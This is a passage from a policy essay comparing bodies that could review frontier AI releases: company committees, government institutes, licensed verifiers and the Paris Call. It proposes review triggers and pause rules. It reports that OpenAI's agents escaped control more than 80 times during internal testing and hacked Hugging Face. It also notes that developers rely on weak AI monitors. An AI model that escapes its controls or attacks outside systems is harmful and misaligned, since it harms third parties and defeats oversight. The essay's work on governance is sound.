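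The institutes can improve a product without refusing it. OpenAI reported in 2025 that American testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a tool that can use websites on a person's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. On the coding scale, this counts as at least a condition in practice. Neither institute appears to have stopped a model in any published case.

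The staff of the British and American government AI institutes work for the public and have technical skills that a volunteer board would struggle to match. But a government can redirect its institute whenever its priorities change. Both governments have already renamed theirs, replacing "safety" with "security" in Britain and with "standards and innovation" in America.

### Licensed private verifiers

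California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state license private organisations to check AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that passed would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. The bill stalled, so no organisation has reviewed a release under it. Later proposals keep much of the design and call these bodies independent verification organisations.

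Supporters hope that competing verifiers will develop better tests than a government agency could write into rules. But developers might choose the most lenient verifier. A state could reduce this risk by assigning verifiers and collecting the fees itself, much as the FDA, not the drug company, chooses who sits on an advisory committee.

A developer refused certification would lose its legal protection but could still deploy the model. The main choice for legislators is therefore how much protection to offer. Developers may not seek certification if the protection is small, but if it is large, a careless verifier could leave injured people without compensation.

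### The bodies compared

| Question | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | British and American institutes | Verifiers under SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers submit? | Safety evaluations for major releases; the full list is not public | Notice of major corporate changes | Only what they agree to share | Evidence for certification, if they want it |
| Who sits? | Part-time directors, nearly all also on the company's board | Trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic | Government staff | Staff of licensed private organisations |
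| Does a no bind? | Yes | It has no vote on releases | No | No, but the developer loses legal protection |
| What happens after release? | The committee can require changes | Trustees can replace directors | Institutes can test again | The verifier could withdraw certification |
| Who can end or weaken it? | The foundation's board, within the agreements with the states | A large majority of shareholders | The government | The state |
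| Which releases did it affect? | Two formal delays and other informal ones | None known | None known to have stopped; some fixes | None, because it never operated |

OpenAI's committee has the most power over a release, while the institutes have the most obvious technical capacity. A developer or legislature could combine the two, for example by letting the committee send a model to an institute and withhold approval until the results arrive.

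### The Paris Call and optional submission

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Developers agreed to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

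These phrases let a developer decide that outside testing isn't appropriate, or that its existing practice is enough. The Call doesn't specify who judges this, and it sets no deadline. If the Call had been in force in July, OpenAI could have run the same hacking tests without outside evaluators and still argued that it had kept this promise.

Seattle's first surveillance ordinance had a similar weakness in its wide exceptions. The Paris Call is looser still, because a company can also avoid its promises by not signing. Google, Meta and xAI have not signed, and neither have the governments of the United States and China. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

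Other parts are firmer. Developers promised, without the same qualifications, to have ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The signatories also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, apart from sensitive material, so an outsider could check whether those findings appear.

Google, Meta and xAI did sign a White House accord on 29 September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. The accord promises independent audits and stronger internal controls, but these are voluntary (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the United States is keeping to self-regulation.

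A stronger clause would name the event that triggers testing, such as the first use of a model with dangerous hacking ability, and require the developer to wait for the results. It would still need an exception for emergencies, with a public explanation afterwards.

### Models at work before release

City boards have mostly reviewed tools when police buy or start using them. AI developers use their own models for months before selling them. The July attack happened during that period of internal use, so a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered it.

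The rule that a city should require approval before first use, including a trial, still applies despite this difference and becomes more important. But a company that runs thousands of experiments can't possibly have each one approved, so review should start when a model crosses a stated level of ability, or when staff want to remove its safeguards or give it access to tools that could cause harm outside the company.

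The reviewers also need evidence that the controls work. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress by evaluators including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The evaluators said many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A reviewer should therefore ask for logs showing that the monitors were running, not just a description of them.

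### Secret and technical evidence

Open meetings are poorly suited to overseeing frontier AI. Oakland can post a police department's draft policy online and invite residents to comment, but an AI developer can't safely publish a working method for breaking into computers, and it has a fair claim to protect some details of how it trains models.

Publication can still cover decisions and incident counts. An attacker can do almost nothing with the fact that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, but the public can learn from it that the 27 disclosed incidents were at most about a third of the total. A reviewing body could receive the full evidence and publicly report what it reviewed, whether it approved, which conditions it set and how many incidents the developer reported. New York's inspector general has a similar role for police surveillance.

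Technical difficulty is a reason to give reviewers staff and access. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the July agents' behaviour about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Outsiders can evidently examine such evidence, though an examination in June would have been more useful.

### Short release cycles

Oakland's commission has ninety days to make a recommendation. If a developer released a new model every two months, a review of that length would still be running when the next model came out, and the developer would have a good argument for ignoring the review.

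The remedy is for reviewers to agree on the tests, the limits and the consequences of failure before the model exists, so that they can decide on each model in days. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was meant to work roughly like this. The company had promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had gone 17 months without an update. When OpenAI judged that Astra had critical hacking ability, the framework did not yet say which safeguards such a model needed. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards when it needed them most. OpenAI did slow its training while it worked on new ones, which is better than continuing without any.

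An annual renewal review is also too slow by itself. A serious incident should trigger an immediate review, and testing should stay paused until reviewers agree to restart it. In July, the pause after the server crash lasted three days.

### Open weights

San Diego cut off nearly all police access to its license plate readers within a day. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off users at least as fast, but not if it has published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. People who have downloaded the weights can keep using them and remove the safeguards.

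Renewal reviews and expiring approvals are almost useless for open weights, because they can stop a developer from distributing the model further but can't remove existing copies. The board therefore has to exert nearly all of its influence before release, which is also when a binding power is easiest to justify. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back. The company released it the following month.

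Withholding a model's weights also has drawbacks, because open weights let researchers study the model and let small organisations use it without depending on one supplier. A developer could first give outside testers access through its own servers, then publish the weights if the results are good. The testers would need to modify the model as a hostile user might, because ordinary use won't show how easily someone could strip out its safeguards.

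### Few outsiders without ties

Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or depend on one for research access. Banning everyone with such a tie would leave a board with few experts. The evidence from drug committees supports a narrower rule for members whose only such tie is to the company under review.

For frontier AI, the rule should also cover customers and investors. The two directors OpenAI added in 2026 don't work for it, but their companies rely on its products. It would be sensible for them to stay out of decisions on releases their companies are waiting for.

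Public institutes avoid part of this problem by paying experts a salary. Their staff may still hope to work for a developer later, so they should declare job negotiations and wait some time before joining a company whose model they tested.

### The case for company or expert control

A developer's own researchers see a model first and know how it behaves under pressure. They raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. A mixed board might have needed weeks to understand the same results, and each extra person with access would have increased the risk of a leak.

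Outside approval could also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for harm. California can sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but it would gain little from suing a group of volunteers who had approved the test, and a company could use their approval as a defence. Detroit's experience also suggests that an outside veto doesn't guarantee a careful decision. A board of experts is more likely to notice a flawed test, and drug regulation depends heavily on such experts.

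These reasons support leaving the daily running of tests to the company and letting experts dominate any body that judges the results, but they give less support to letting the company decide alone. OpenAI's staff had the relevant expertise in June 2026 and still advised that the tests did not have to stop. The company also gains from moving quickly, while Hugging Face, which had no say in the tests, bore some of the consequences.

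Experts have no special authority on how much risk other people should accept for a better model. Elected officials, or a mixed board answerable to them, are better placed to set a limit on that risk and to decide which incidents the public must hear about. Experts can then judge whether a particular model is within the limit.

One workable rule would let either the developer or an outside reviewer stop a test or release, but require both to agree before it resumes. OpenAI's researchers could have held back Astra without asking anyone. After the server crash on 4 July, the reviewer would have had to agree before the hacking tests restarted, and would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing since May. The reviewer might also have missed the danger. Delays would also put a developer at a disadvantage to rivals that didn't follow the rule, so a legislature would need to apply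 it to all developers.
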